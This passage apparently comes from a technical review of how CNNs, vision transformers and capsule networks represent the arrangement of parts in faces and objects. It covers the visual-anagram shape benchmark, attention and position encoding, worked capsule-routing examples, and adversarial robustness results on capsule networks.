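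A large template, like the "eye above mouth" filter in the earlier toy example, records the spatial relation between features before pooling discards their positions. On this view, training on identity would make a CNN more holistic by favouring filters that span several features, although Tan and Poggio leave open how large templates arise.

Tan and Poggio predict that the different measures of holistic processing should correlate with one another because, in their account, one property controls them all. In Leong and colleagues' experiment with people, the measures mostly did not correlate, which is a problem for the account as a theory of human perception.

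*A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches* describes another model of the same general kind. Its layer corresponding to Tan and Poggio's final one showed little or no inversion effect. A clear effect appeared only in a further layer, so template matching may not be the only stage where the effect can arise.

Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026), in *Holistic Face Processing Emerges Through Contextual Part Enrichment in Face-Trained Vision Transformers*, traced how one feature affects the coding of another inside trained networks. They first confirmed that four face-trained models show the inversion effect and three others do not. They then studied the transformers among them, because a vision transformer keeps separate activations for each patch of the image, which researchers can follow from layer to layer.

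The researchers changed only the nose and recorded the activations of the surrounding patches with the original nose and with the new one. This separated the new information that the nose itself supplies from any change it causes in how the network codes the neighbouring parts, since either might change the identity that the network represents. The altered coding of the neighbouring parts was enough to shift the identity in the transformers trained on faces, but not in those trained on objects. The nose's influence on its neighbours also fell sharply when the face was upside down.

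This comes close to McKone and colleagues' definition of holistic processing. But the result does not necessarily apply to CNNs, because a CNN can combine an eye and a nose only in layers whose receptive fields include both.

### Where face-trained networks still differ from people

Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, tested people and two face-trained CNNs, AlexNet and VGG-19, on pictures of ten celebrities. Some were Mooney faces, two-tone black-and-white images that people can often see as faces even though the features are unclear. Others had reversed contrast, like a photographic negative. The table shows how often people and the CNNs identified the celebrity.

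| Picture | People | CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Blurred, contrast reversed | 69.8% | 24.2% |
| Mooney | 76.2% | 37.5% |
| Mooney, contrast reversed | 53.1% | 18.0% |

Reversing the contrast of a face leaves its features in place, so the CNNs should have performed better if they had learned the layout separately from the look of the features. But they build any sensitivity to layout from the responses of local filters, and contrast reversal changes those responses from the first layer on. The edge filter described at the start gave 21 when the bright side was on the left. Swapping the two brightness values changes this to −21, which a ReLU turns into 0. Other filters will respond to the reversed edge, but the later layers then receive a combination of responses that did not occur in training. A face-trained network can therefore be sensitive to arrangement and still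 fail when the arrangement is intact.

Commercial systems differ from human perception in another way. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, tested six, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, in the summer of 2019. They computed the average difference in shape and colour between male and female faces, and added it to photographs to change a person's apparent sex. They used the same method to change apparent race from white to African American. They then checked whether each system matched the altered photograph to a different, unaltered photograph of the same person.

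Five of the six systems accepted between 89% and 100% of the faces whose sex had been changed. The sixth accepted 43% of the men made to look female and 30% of the women made to look male. Changing race had more effect, with acceptance rates from 0% to 76%. Hancock and colleagues assume that a person would immediately reject such pairs.

The system that did best on ordinary photographs, with 6 errors in 700 trials, was among the most likely to accept altered ones, so poor recognition ability does not explain the matches. People were right only about 70% of the time on the same ordinary tests. Hancock and colleagues point out that the systems learn to ignore whatever varies between photographs of one person, and that a match here is "not necessarily wrong", since the underlying face is the same.

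The experiment used altered faces with a normal layout, so it did not test rearranged features. But it shows why a system's still matching an altered face is weak evidence that the network failed to register the change. Each system reports a match whenever the similarity passes a threshold, which its makers chose for natural photographs. Swapping an eye and the mouth could change the embedding substantially and still leave the similarity above that threshold.

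### Shuffled tiles and things that look like faces

People often see a face in an electrical outlet or a piece of wood. These objects have no real eyes or mouths, so the impression has to come mostly from how their parts are arranged. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) showed such pictures to six models. Three are language models that accept images, two are versions of CLIP built on vision transformers, and one is a plain vision transformer, so none is a CNN.

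Each model had to choose between "human", "animal", "cartoon", "alien" and "other". The main comparison used 400 face-like regions that people had read as something other than human. Chen and colleagues cut each region into an 8-by-8 grid and shuffled the tiles, and they also replaced it with a plain patch of its average colour. The table gives the share of "human" answers when the prompt described the categories as kinds of face. (The plain vision transformer received no prompt.)

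| Model | Face-like region | Tiles shuffled | Average colour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 59.0% | 100% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Vision transformer | 5.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 answers "human" less often once the face-like arrangement is gone, as one would hope. But the tiles are small enough to break up whatever looked like an eye, so the drop could come from losing the parts rather than the arrangement.

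An increase in "human" answers after the shuffle is harder to explain. The smaller CLIP model answered "human" more than four times as often after the shuffle as before it, and more often than it did for photographs of real people. Qwen2-VL seems to answer "human" by default when an image contains no useful information. Its descriptions of 20 patches of plain colour all included a person.

The wording of the categories affected the answers as much as the picture did. Given only the category names, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 11.0% of the face-like regions and 5.8% of the shuffled ones. When the prompt added that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, those figures rose to 96.2% and 100%. For the smaller CLIP model, using four descriptions of each category instead of one reversed the result, and the figure was 36.2% before shuffling and 22.0% after. A demonstration that a network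 accepts a scrambled face should therefore also test it on a picture with no face, which the tutorials do not do.

CNNs respond to face-like objects too. The five object-trained networks that Zhao, Chen and colleagues fitted with a new last layer classified 13% to 20% of pictures of face-like objects as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of pictures of ordinary objects. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, studied CNNs trained on various combinations of face and object tasks. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, a network trained both to identify people and to categorise objects relied on face-like features when it classified face-like objects as faces. Neither result shows how much the networks' responses depended on local features, such as eye-like shapes, and how much on the arrangement of those features.

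An untrained CNN can contain units that favour whole faces. *Modeling biological face recognition with deep convolutional neural networks* (van Dyck and Gruber, 2022) reviews an experiment by Baek and colleagues on networks with random weights. Some units in these networks responded selectively to faces, and responded more to the global configuration of a face than to a local one. Finding such units in a trained network therefore does not prove that the network learned to use the arrangement of features, or that its answers depend on that arrangement.

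The brain has a similar mixture. *Invariant visual object recognition* describes neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that stop responding to a face when its eyes, nose and mouth are rearranged, and others that respond to eyes or a mouth alone. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, researchers cut pictures of face-like objects into quarters and shuffled them. The monkeys' face cells still preferred these pictures to other objects, but less strongly than they preferred the intact versions. The quarters were much larger than Chen and colleagues' tiles and left more of the parts whole, so the cells still had plenty of local features to respond to.

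## Which networks learn to use arrangement

CNNs trained to recognise people respond to where the features of a face are, while CNNs trained to name objects mostly don't. But the experiments that showed this used different pictures and measures, so their results can't be used to rank networks. Ranking them would require a single test that works on any network.

In *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) tested how sensitive 92 networks were to the arrangement of an image's parts. For each network, they measured how similar its internal responses stayed when they moved, rotated or resized a photograph, then subtracted how similar the responses stayed when they shuffled tiles cut from the photograph. A perfect score would be 1. The networks scored low because shuffling changed their responses too little, especially with large tiles, and rotation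 changed them too much. Training a ResNet-50 on stylised images, which greatly increases its shape bias, raised its score only from 0.242 to 0.250.

Part of a score like this may reflect the seams between shuffled tiles rather than the arrangement.

### Two animals from sixteen pieces

Visual anagrams avoid the problem because both arrangements are proper pictures. Doshi and colleagues made theirs in 2025 by adapting a method from Geng, Park and Owens. Each anagram is a set of 16 square pieces that form, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

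The pieces come from a diffusion model, a program that starts with random noise and removes a little at each step to make a picture that matches a caption. At each step, the model predicts the noise once for the current picture, with a caption describing a wolf, and once for the same picture with its 16 squares rearranged, with a caption describing an elephant. The program puts the squares of the second prediction back in their original places, combines the two predictions and removes the result from the picture. The finished picture looks like a wolf, and its rearrangement looks like an elephant. Every caption also specifies simple black paint on a grey background, so colour and surface provide little information about which animal is shown.

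The benchmark has 72 such pairs, drawn from nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. ImageNet has several labels for most of these (five for cats, for example), so each animal's score is that of its highest-scoring label, and the network's answer is the animal with the highest score. The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is then

CSS = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

where N is the number of pairs, and cᵢ is 1 if the network names both images in pair i correctly and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%.

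The score is useful because it requires both answers. Suppose a network ignores arrangement and always answers "wolf" for a certain set of pieces. It could name half of all the images correctly, but its CSS would be 0, which is worse than guessing. Damaging a network's texture recognition can raise its shape bias but not its CSS.

The pieces are 64 pixels wide, and a join between two of them could itself form a telltale feature. BagNets provide a check on this, since their small patches can straddle a join but cannot relate distant pieces. They score close to chance, so fine detail at the joins is not enough. But this excludes only features that fit within 33 pixels. A network that recognised an elephant's head across two neighbouring pieces would also do well, without relating the head to the legs. (The match between the images is not quite exact either. The researchers trimmed each image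 from 256 to 224 pixels before testing, which removes up to a quarter of the width of a piece at the edge.)

### How 86 models scored

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The table lists the scores they report for some of these models. The ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy is repeated from the earlier comparison with BagNets. SigLIP, like CLIP, learns to match images with captions. In the transformers' names, B stands for the medium "base" size, and the last number is the width of a patch in pixels.

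| Model | Trained on | ImageNet top-1 | CSS | Pairs correct, of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | Labels | 41.4% | 2.8% | 2 |
| BagNet-17 | Labels | 55.1% | 1.4% | 1 |
| BagNet-33 | Labels | 61.3% | 5.5% | 4 |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | Labels | 76.1% | 16.7% | 12 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Labels | 76.4% | 23.6% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 (transformer) | Images alone | 84.1% | 61.1% | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Captions | 75.0% | 77.8% | 56 |

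ImageNet accuracy does not determine CSS. The ResNet-50, the ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP model are within about a point and a half of one another on ImageNet, but SigLIP gets more than three times as many anagram pairs right as either of the others. DINOv2 scores nine points higher than SigLIP on ImageNet but lower on anagrams.

For comparison, people saw each of the 144 images for 750 milliseconds, followed by half a second of visual noise, and then picked one of nine icons. The best models come close to the human score. Doshi and colleagues plot that score as a line but do not give the number.

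A difference of five pairs, such as the one between the ResNet-50 and the ViT-B/16, could easily be due to chance, but the overall ranking is reliable. Doshi and colleagues made a second set of 1,440 pairs, and the models' scores on the two sets correlated at 0.99.

Shape bias and CSS overlap only in part. Their correlation across the models is 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Doshi and colleagues used a version of shape bias that corrects for low accuracy:

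corrected shape bias = √(n_s / (n_s + n_t)) × √(n_s / n)

where n_s and n_t are the numbers of shape and texture answers, as before, and n is the number of images. The correction does not remove the problem. In the earlier example of a network that loses most of its texture answers and gains no shape answers, the corrected score still rises from 0.21 to 0.40. That may be why stylised training, adversarial training and a method that silences all but the strongest units all raised shape bias while barely affecting CSS.

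The ResNet-50 gets 12 pairs, while BagNet-33 gets 4 and a network that ignored arrangement would get none. So the ResNet-50 does use arrangement a little, or at least uses some parts wider than 33 pixels.

Some models may score lower because their training included few similar pictures. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, while the captioned web images used to train other models probably include many paintings of wolves. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models can recognise single anagram images. The paint style alone is therefore unlikely to cause the failures, but it could still widen the gap between models.

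A high CSS also doesn't mean that a model would reject a rearranged face. In an anagram, the new order forms another animal that the model has a label for, but swapping a face's mouth and one eye doesn't form a different object.

### What attention does

The highest scorers are all vision transformers. A ViT-B/16 cuts a 224-pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and turns each into a list of numbers. From each patch's list, a layer computes three further lists, called its query, key and value. To update patch i, the layer compares its query with the key of every patch j:

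sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Here the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and d is the length of the lists. The layer converts these scores into weights that add up to 1,

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + …)

and adds the weighted sum of all the values to patch i's list. This step is called attention. Suppose there are only three patches, and the query from an eye scores 2 with a mouth and 0 with itself and with a patch of background. The weights are then 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of what the eye's patch takes in comes from the mouth. Unlike a CNN, a transformer can combine the two in its first layer, however far apart they are. An extra list, the class token, gathers information from all the patches and often serves as the embedding.

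These formulas don't depend on where a patch is. If the patches changed places, each would receive the same update as before, and the class token would be unchanged. A transformer without position information is therefore as insensitive to patch order as a global average, and for the same reason.

Most vision transformers solve this by adding a learned list of numbers to each patch before the first layer, with a different list for each position. The standard ViT-B/16, which has a CSS of 23.6%, does this. Another solution is to encode the offset between two patches. Rotary position embedding does this by rotating pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the patch's position. If a query at column m is rotated by mθ and a key at column n by nθ, their dot product depends on position only through (m − n)θ, so "a mouth three rows below" is the same relation anywhere in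 the image.

Doshi and colleagues tested five variants of ViT-B/16 that were trained on labels and encode relative position. One with a simpler scheme scored 38.9%, and those with rotary embeddings scored between 48.6% and 52.8%, more than twice the standard network's score. The comparison isolates the effect of position encoding only if the variants were otherwise trained the same way, but the gain is large and fits the idea that a network has to represent where parts are relative to one another.

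### Near patches, distant patches

Patches in a transformer exchange information only through attention, so an experimenter can block some of that exchange and measure the effect. Doshi and colleagues did this to DINOv2-B/14, which divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. In one layer at a time, they let each patch attend only to patches within one or two steps of it, or only to patches further away. The class token could always attend to everything.

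Restricting DINOv2's attention to nearby patches changed the class token and substantially lowered CSS, most of all in the middle layers. Restricting it to distant patches had little or no effect. Limiting attention to nearby patches had less effect in the label-trained ViT-B/16. Doshi and colleagues conclude that attention beyond two patches is necessary and sufficient for DINOv2's score.

However, the near-only restriction is much more severe than the distant-only one. At most 13 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, counting horizontal and vertical steps and including the patch itself (1 + 4 + 8). The near-only version therefore removes about 95% of the 256 patches, and the distant-only version about 5%. Some of the damage may come from the number of patches removed rather than their distance. Letting each patch attend to 13 patches scattered over the image would separate the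 two effects. A similar restriction had a weaker effect on the ViT-B/16, which suggests that the number removed doesn't explain all of the damage, although that network also had less CSS to lose.

The middle layers matter in larger models too. In four sizes of DINOv2, the researchers blocked distant attention in all the layers either before or after a certain point. Blocking it in the middle layers changed the final class token most.

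### Shared pieces or shared animal

The other probe works on CNNs as well. Doshi and colleagues took 60 pairs of images of each of three kinds and compared the embeddings within each pair by cosine similarity, layer by layer:

- the same pieces forming different animals, such as a wolf and its anagram elephant
- different pieces forming different animals
- different pieces forming the same animal, such as two wolves

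The influence of the pieces is the similarity of an anagram pair minus that of a pair with no pieces in common. If an anagram wolf and elephant have a similarity of 0.8, and a wolf and an elephant with no pieces in common have a similarity of 0.5, the influence is 0.3.

EVA-CLIP G/14 is a large transformer trained on captioned images, with a CSS of 77.8%. In its early layers, the similarity between two images depended mostly on the pieces they shared. Just past the middle of the network, images of the same animal began to grow more similar. By the final layers, a wolf and an elephant were equally similar whether or not they shared all 16 pieces.

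The ResNet-50 never made this transition. From the first layer to the last, an anagram wolf was more similar to the elephant made from its pieces than to another wolf. Sharing a category raised the similarity only slightly, and only at the end of the network. This is the most direct test here of the claim that a CNN represents a rearranged object much like the original, and it includes a comparison that a similarity of 0.9 reported alone would lack. The result comes from an object-trained CNN and painted animals, so it does not carry over to face-trained networks, where moving the features can change the embedding more than replacing them.

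In models with a higher CSS, the pieces tended to have less influence in the last layer (a correlation of −0.70) and the category more (0.80). These correlations don't seem to depend on training with category labels. They were even stronger among the DINOv2 models (−0.86 and 0.94), which were trained without labels, though there were only eight of those.

### Letters in place of features

The anagrams show how existing networks treat arrangement. In *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025) instead trained new networks and controlled whether arrangement was useful for each task.

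Each pattern contains four handwritten letters on a five-by-five grid. In the letter task, the categories differ in their letters but share a layout. In the layout task, every category contains L, R, N and M, and only the layout differs. A trained network receives one example from each of four new categories and a further pattern, which the researchers may have rotated or shrunk. The network assigns this pattern to the category whose example has the nearest embedding. The seven networks were three ResNets, including a ResNet-50, and four recurrent CNNs.

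All the networks learned both tasks. With only four training categories, they did worse on layouts, but they soon reached their best performance as the number of categories grew, even though the total number of training images stayed the same. Networks trained on layouts performed almost as well when the patterns contained letters that were not in their training images, whereas those trained on letters did much worse.

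Jang and colleagues then trained networks on patterns in which the letters and the layout each identified the category, and tested them with only one of the two clues. The networks did much better with the layout alone. Recurrent connections made no noticeable difference. Of two networks pretrained on ImageNet, a ViT-B/16 relied more on layout than a ResNet-50. Networks also relied more on layout after ordinary classification training than after training that pulls each image towards the average embedding of its category, so the standard training objective does not by itself make a CNN rely on parts.

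This looks like the reverse of what CNNs do with photographs, where they rely more on parts than on arrangement. The kind of layout may explain the difference. The categories in the layout task seem to differ in which cells of the grid are occupied, so a network could tell them apart by where the ink is, without registering which letter is in which cell. The success with unfamiliar letters also suggests this. Such a cue covers the whole pattern, which would make it highly available in Hermann and colleagues' sense. Exchanging the mouth and an eye changes only what occupies each place, not which places are occupied, so a network could do very well on these layouts and still miss the exchange.

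Whether layout is the more robust cue is less clear than the title of Jang, Sinha and Boix (2024) suggests. In a preprint, they concluded that layout gave more robust recognition than letters when they rotated or shrank the patterns. In the published article, they call the two comparable. Layout has a clear advantage when the letters are new, and networks trained on layouts did slightly better than those trained on letters when tested on patterns that contained both cues.

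To find out where in the network each cue matters, Jang and colleagues took the 20 patterns that most strongly activated each unit and calculated

sensitivity = 1 − H / log₂ 4

where H is the entropy of the four categories among those patterns, a measure of how evenly they are mixed. If all 20 come from one category, H is 0 and the sensitivity is 1. If there are five from each, H is 2 and the sensitivity is 0. They did this once with the categories defined by letters and once with them defined by layout. In the ResNet-50, units in the early layers were more sensitive to letters and units in the later layers to layout.

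In *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation*, Tang, Chin and colleagues (2022) showed pictures of scenes to four CNNs, again including a ResNet-50, and found the opposite order. Changing the layout of the objects affected the early layers more, and changing the objects themselves affected the later layers more. The results may be compatible, because early feature maps change whenever an object moves, as the responses move with it, but whether later layers keep that information depends on whether it helps with the task.

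### From letters to faces

Jang and colleagues repeated the comparison with faces. They trained networks on photographs of 70 to 350 people, which they rotated and shrank, and tested them on two sets of computer-generated faces. The faces in one set differed in their features, such as eye size and mouth width. The faces in the other set had the same features, but the eyes, nose and mouth were in slightly different positions.

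The face-trained networks were notably better at telling apart the faces that differed in layout than those in the other set. Networks trained on 350 ImageNet categories did not show this advantage. The gap between the two sets depends partly on how large the researchers made each change, but that can't explain why the two kinds of network differed, because all of them were tested on the same faces.

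The earlier test of feature spacing in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* did not include that comparison. Together the experiments are good evidence that CNNs become sensitive to second-order relations by learning to identify people, but neither experiment tested faces with one feature in another's place, such as a mouth where an eye should be.

### Architecture, objective or data?

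Transformers are at the top of the ranking of the 86 models and CNNs are at the bottom. The ranking alone doesn't show that architecture causes this difference, because training objective, training data and size vary along with architecture.

A transformer design is evidently not enough for a network to learn to use arrangement. With ordinary label training, the standard ViT-B/16 got 17 pairs right and the ResNet-50 got 12. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) states that label-trained CNNs and label-trained transformers both fail the test, even when their accuracy matches that of successful models. This is too sweeping, because label-trained transformers with rotary embeddings scored about 50%, not far below DINOv2-B/14.

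SigLIP's ViT-B/16 scores 54 points more than the standard ViT-B/16 with much the same architecture, so something about its training must matter. It could be the captions, or the number and variety of images. The two networks also choose their answers differently, since SigLIP compares the image with written category names, while the label-trained network uses a layer fitted to ImageNet labels. DINOv2's success shows only that captions aren't essential.

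Doshi and colleagues favour the training objective as the explanation. DINOv2 trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network. The student receives small crops of an image while the teacher receives large ones, which may force the student to relate a part to the whole. Training on captions could work similarly, by tying an image to a description of everything in it. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing pixels, don't show the mid-network shift from pieces to animals. Like DINOv2, they are transformers trained without labels, which makes the contrast informative, but they were trained on a different set of images.

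A more controlled comparison casts doubt on the role of the small crops. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) varied the crops in DINO-style training and examined whether the patches of one part of an object, such as a leg, had similar features. Two large crops of the same image were enough to produce this similarity. With one large crop and eight small ones, the patch features became fragmented, even though this setup matches small crops to a large one, as the explanation requires. Large crops from different images also failed. Matching two broad views of the same scene seems to be what matters. However, the comparison relies on coloured maps of patch features and does not measure CSS. A network could group the patches of a leg correctly and still not register where the leg is.

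*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for the difference inside the networks, using 5,000 ImageNet images. It splits each patch's list of numbers into three parts:

list = overall average + position part + content part

The position part is the average at that grid position across all images, minus the overall average. The content part is the remainder, which depends on the particular image.

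In DINOv2-B/14, the position parts keep a two-dimensional grid structure through every layer, so neighbouring patches stay neighbours. In a label-trained ViT-B/16, they collapse towards a single line by the fifth layer. DINOv2's content parts also change more from layer to layer, which the paper interprets as patches gaining information about their surroundings. On this reading, DINOv2 comes to represent an eye as part of a face, while the label-trained network refines its representation of the eye itself.

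That would explain the CSS gap, but the evidence is limited because it comes from only two models. They differ in both their objective and their training images, and the analysis did not test whether restoring the grid in the weaker network would raise its CSS. The label-trained network also retains some information about position. In its middle layers, a linear readout could still recover a patch's location, though less accurately than in DINOv2. By the deepest layers, accuracy had fallen to about 20% in both networks.

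The 86 models include CNNs trained on up to a billion images, but no CNNs trained with captions, as SigLIP was, or with DINOv2's objective. The CNNs' low scores could therefore reflect how people usually train them as much as what convolution makes easy to learn.

A small experiment suggests that changing the training objective can at least affect what a CNN relies on. In *Towards Holistic Vision in Deep Neural Networks*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary CNN alongside a BagNet, with a penalty whenever the two developed similar internal representations. The images were handwritten digits in which colour and shape each identified the digit. When the researchers shuffled the colours after training, the BagNet's accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance, while the CNN's was 42.6%. When they removed the shapes and left the colours, the BagNet scored 80.2% and the CNN 21.7%. The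 penalty evidently made the CNN rely less on colour, the local cue. But a digit's shape is just one or two connected strokes, so the experiment doesn't test whether the penalty would make a CNN relate separate parts.

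## Networks that represent parts and their positions explicitly

Hinton proposed networks built from capsules to keep the information about position that pooling loses. A capsule is a group of units whose outputs indicate whether a part is present and its pose, meaning its position, orientation and size. The poses of the mouth and the nose each imply where the whole face should be. If the two implied faces coincide, the capsule for "face" becomes active. If the mouth is where an eye should be, it implies a face too high in the picture to match the one the nose implies.

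### Dynamic routing, step by step

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced the best-known design in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017). Each capsule outputs a vector whose length, always below 1, represents the probability that a part or object is present. The vector's direction encodes the pose and other properties of that part or object.

Suppose the capsule for part i outputs the vector uᵢ. The network multiplies it by a learned matrix Wᵢⱼ to predict the vector of each possible whole j:

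pᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

The matrix from "mouth" to "face" can therefore encode where a face should be, given its mouth. Each part then divides its influence among the possible wholes, using coupling coefficients that add up to 1:

cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / (exp(bᵢ₁) + exp(bᵢ₂) + …)

The b values start at 0, so at first a part counts equally towards every whole. The network adds up the weighted predictions for each whole,

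sⱼ = c₁ⱼ p₁ⱼ + c₂ⱼ p₂ⱼ + …

and applies a squashing function, which keeps the direction of the sum and changes its length:

vⱼ = |sⱼ|² / (1 + |sⱼ|²) × sⱼ / |sⱼ|

Here |sⱼ| is the length of sⱼ. A sum of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01, and one of length 3 shrinks to 0.9. Finally, the network measures how well each prediction agrees with the result, and adds that to b:

new bᵢⱼ = old bᵢⱼ + pᵢⱼ · vⱼ

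When a part's prediction points the same way as the whole's vector, their dot product is large, so the part counts more towards that whole in the next round. The best network in the paper ran three rounds.

### An intact and a rearranged face

A toy network might have four part capsules (two eyes, a nose and a mouth) and two wholes, a face and a house. Each vector has two numbers. For the face, (1, 0) means that its centre is in the middle of the picture, (0, 1) that it is much too high and (0, −1) much too low. Facial parts predict nothing about houses, so their vectors for the house are all zeros.

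In the intact face, all four parts predict (1, 0). Each coupling coefficient starts at 0.50, so the weighted sum is (2, 0), which the squashing function shortens to a length of 0.8. Each part's agreement with this result is 0.8, which raises its coupling to the face from 0.50 to 0.69.

If the mouth and one eye are swapped, the nose and the other eye still predict (1, 0), but the mouth predicts (0, 1) and the displaced eye predicts (0, −1). The last two predictions cancel out, so the sum is (1, 0) and its squashed length is 0.5. The coupling of the nose and the other eye rises to 0.62, while that of the displaced parts stays at 0.50 because their agreement is zero.

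| Length of the face vector | Intact face | Rearranged face |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| After round 2 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| After round 3 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

The capsules do detect the rearrangement, unlike the earlier toy CNN, which averaged its eye, nose and mouth maps. But the face vector is still far longer than the house vector, whose length is 0, so a network that chooses the longest vector would still classify the image as a face. Routing strengthens the parts that agree but doesn't require all of them to agree. In this example, it even reduces the difference that rearrangement makes to the face vector's length, from 0.30 to 0.23, because that difference comes mostly from the first round, when conflicting predictions cancel.

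A capsule network does not necessarily reject a face whose parts disagree, although it is usually described as doing so. Training could make a network stricter, but Sabour and colleagues used only intact digits, so their network never had to learn to reject jumbled ones. They trained it to give the correct digit's capsule a length of at least 0.9 and the others at most 0.1. In Diehl's small experiment, the capsule network with dynamic routing accepted rearranged faces somewhat more often than the plain CNN did.

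### What the first capsule networks achieved

Sabour and colleagues tested their network, CapsNet, mainly on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. CapsNet had an error rate of 0.25%, compared with 0.39% for a CNN with four times as many parameters. To test whether CapsNet was also more robust to changes of viewpoint, they trained both kinds of network on digits placed at random on a larger black square, then tested them on affNIST, in which the digits are also slightly rotated, slanted or stretched. They stopped training CapsNet early so that both networks had about 99.2% accuracy on undistorted digits. On affNIST, CapsNet's accuracy was 79% and the CNN's was 66%.

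A year later, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst proposed a second design in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (2018). Each capsule represents presence with a number and pose with a separate four-by-four matrix. Multiplying a part's pose matrix by a learned matrix gives a prediction, called a "vote", for the pose of the whole. Moving the camera changes the poses of the parts and the whole together, so votes that agreed before still agree afterwards.

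The routing procedure looks for a tight cluster of votes, using expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method that alternates between assigning points to clusters and recalculating the clusters. A whole becomes active if its total cost is low. For each of the 16 numbers in the pose, the cost is

cost = (β + ln σ) × R

where σ is the spread of the votes, R is the total weight of the votes assigned to that whole, and β is learned. If four votes count fully and their spread doubles, the cost rises by 4 × ln 2, or about 2.8. Disagreement therefore counts directly against the whole, although the procedure can also reduce the weight of a stray vote.

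The capsule network had an error rate of 1.4% on smallNORB, a set of photographs of toy animals, people, airplanes, cars and trucks, all painted the same green so that only shape distinguishes them. The previous best was 2.56%. Repeated routing evidently mattered, because the error rate was 9.7% with one round and 1.8% with three (before averaging over several crops of each image). In another test, a capsule network and a CNN were trained on a limited range of camera angles around the toy. When the two were matched at 3.7% error on those angles, the capsule network had 13.5% error on new angles and the CNN had 20%.

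These are good results on viewpoint, the first of Hinton's complaints about CNNs, but the experiments didn't test rearrangement. Slanting a digit or viewing a toy truck from another angle shifts all the parts together in the image, and no test image had parts in the wrong places.

### A CNN with average pooling does better

In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) examined CapsNet's components to find out which ones helped. The CNN in the 2017 comparison ended in fully connected layers, with no global average pooling, so they built another CNN from CapsNet's two convolutional layers, followed by global average pooling and one linear layer. The table shows results on affNIST for networks that all scored about 99.2% on undistorted digits.

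| Network | Parameters | affNIST |
|---|---|---|
| CNN with fully connected layers | 35.4 million | 66% |
| CapsNet | 13.5 million | 79% |
| CapsNet without routing | 13.5 million | 81.8% |
| CapsNet, matrices shared across positions | 7.5 million | 89.0% |
| CapsNet, shared matrices, no routing | 7.5 million | 93.2% |
| CNN with global average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.1% |

Removing the routing helped in both versions, but sharing the matrices helped most. CapsNet has a separate matrix for every position, so what it learns about a stroke in one place does not carry over to another. With shared matrices and no routing, the capsule layer works much like a convolution followed by average pooling, and Gu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the pooling.

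The winning CNN discards position at the end, which capsules were supposed to prevent. Discarding exact positions helps on affNIST because the test measures tolerance of distortion, not sensitivity to arrangement. The CNN is still sensitive to layout. By the earlier formula, the units it averages have receptive fields 17 pixels wide, and an ordinary MNIST digit fits in a 20-pixel box, so one unit can respond to most of a digit at once.

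Capsules did better on overlapping digits, where a network has to identify two digits drawn on top of each other. The CNN with average pooling did significantly worse than CapsNet, and removing the routing lowered CapsNet's accuracy from 93.3% to 90.1%. A CNN with large filters and fully connected layers did best, with 97.1% against 95.2% for CapsNet. Gu and colleagues beat CapsNet on each task, but they used different CNNs to do it.

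### Adversarial attacks on capsules

Hinton and colleagues also reported that matrix capsules resisted adversarial examples better than a CNN. They used white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows all the network's weights and can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error. The simplest attack changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the error. It pushed the CNN's accuracy well below the 20% expected from guessing, but never pushed the capsule network's accuracy that low. The capsule network had a similar advantage against an attack that takes several smaller steps.

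The 2021 comparison on affNIST contains no adversarial experiments. Gu and colleagues thought the question of adversarial robustness too unsettled for a firm conclusion, but two of them had tested it in another paper. *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (Gu, Wu and Tresp, 2021) compared a ResNet-18 with a capsule network that used the same ResNet-18 to extract its part capsules. Both classified about 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that alters an image in many small steps while keeping the change to each pixel within a limit, here 3.1% of the brightness range, reduced the ResNet's accuracy to 0% and the capsule network's to 17.3%.

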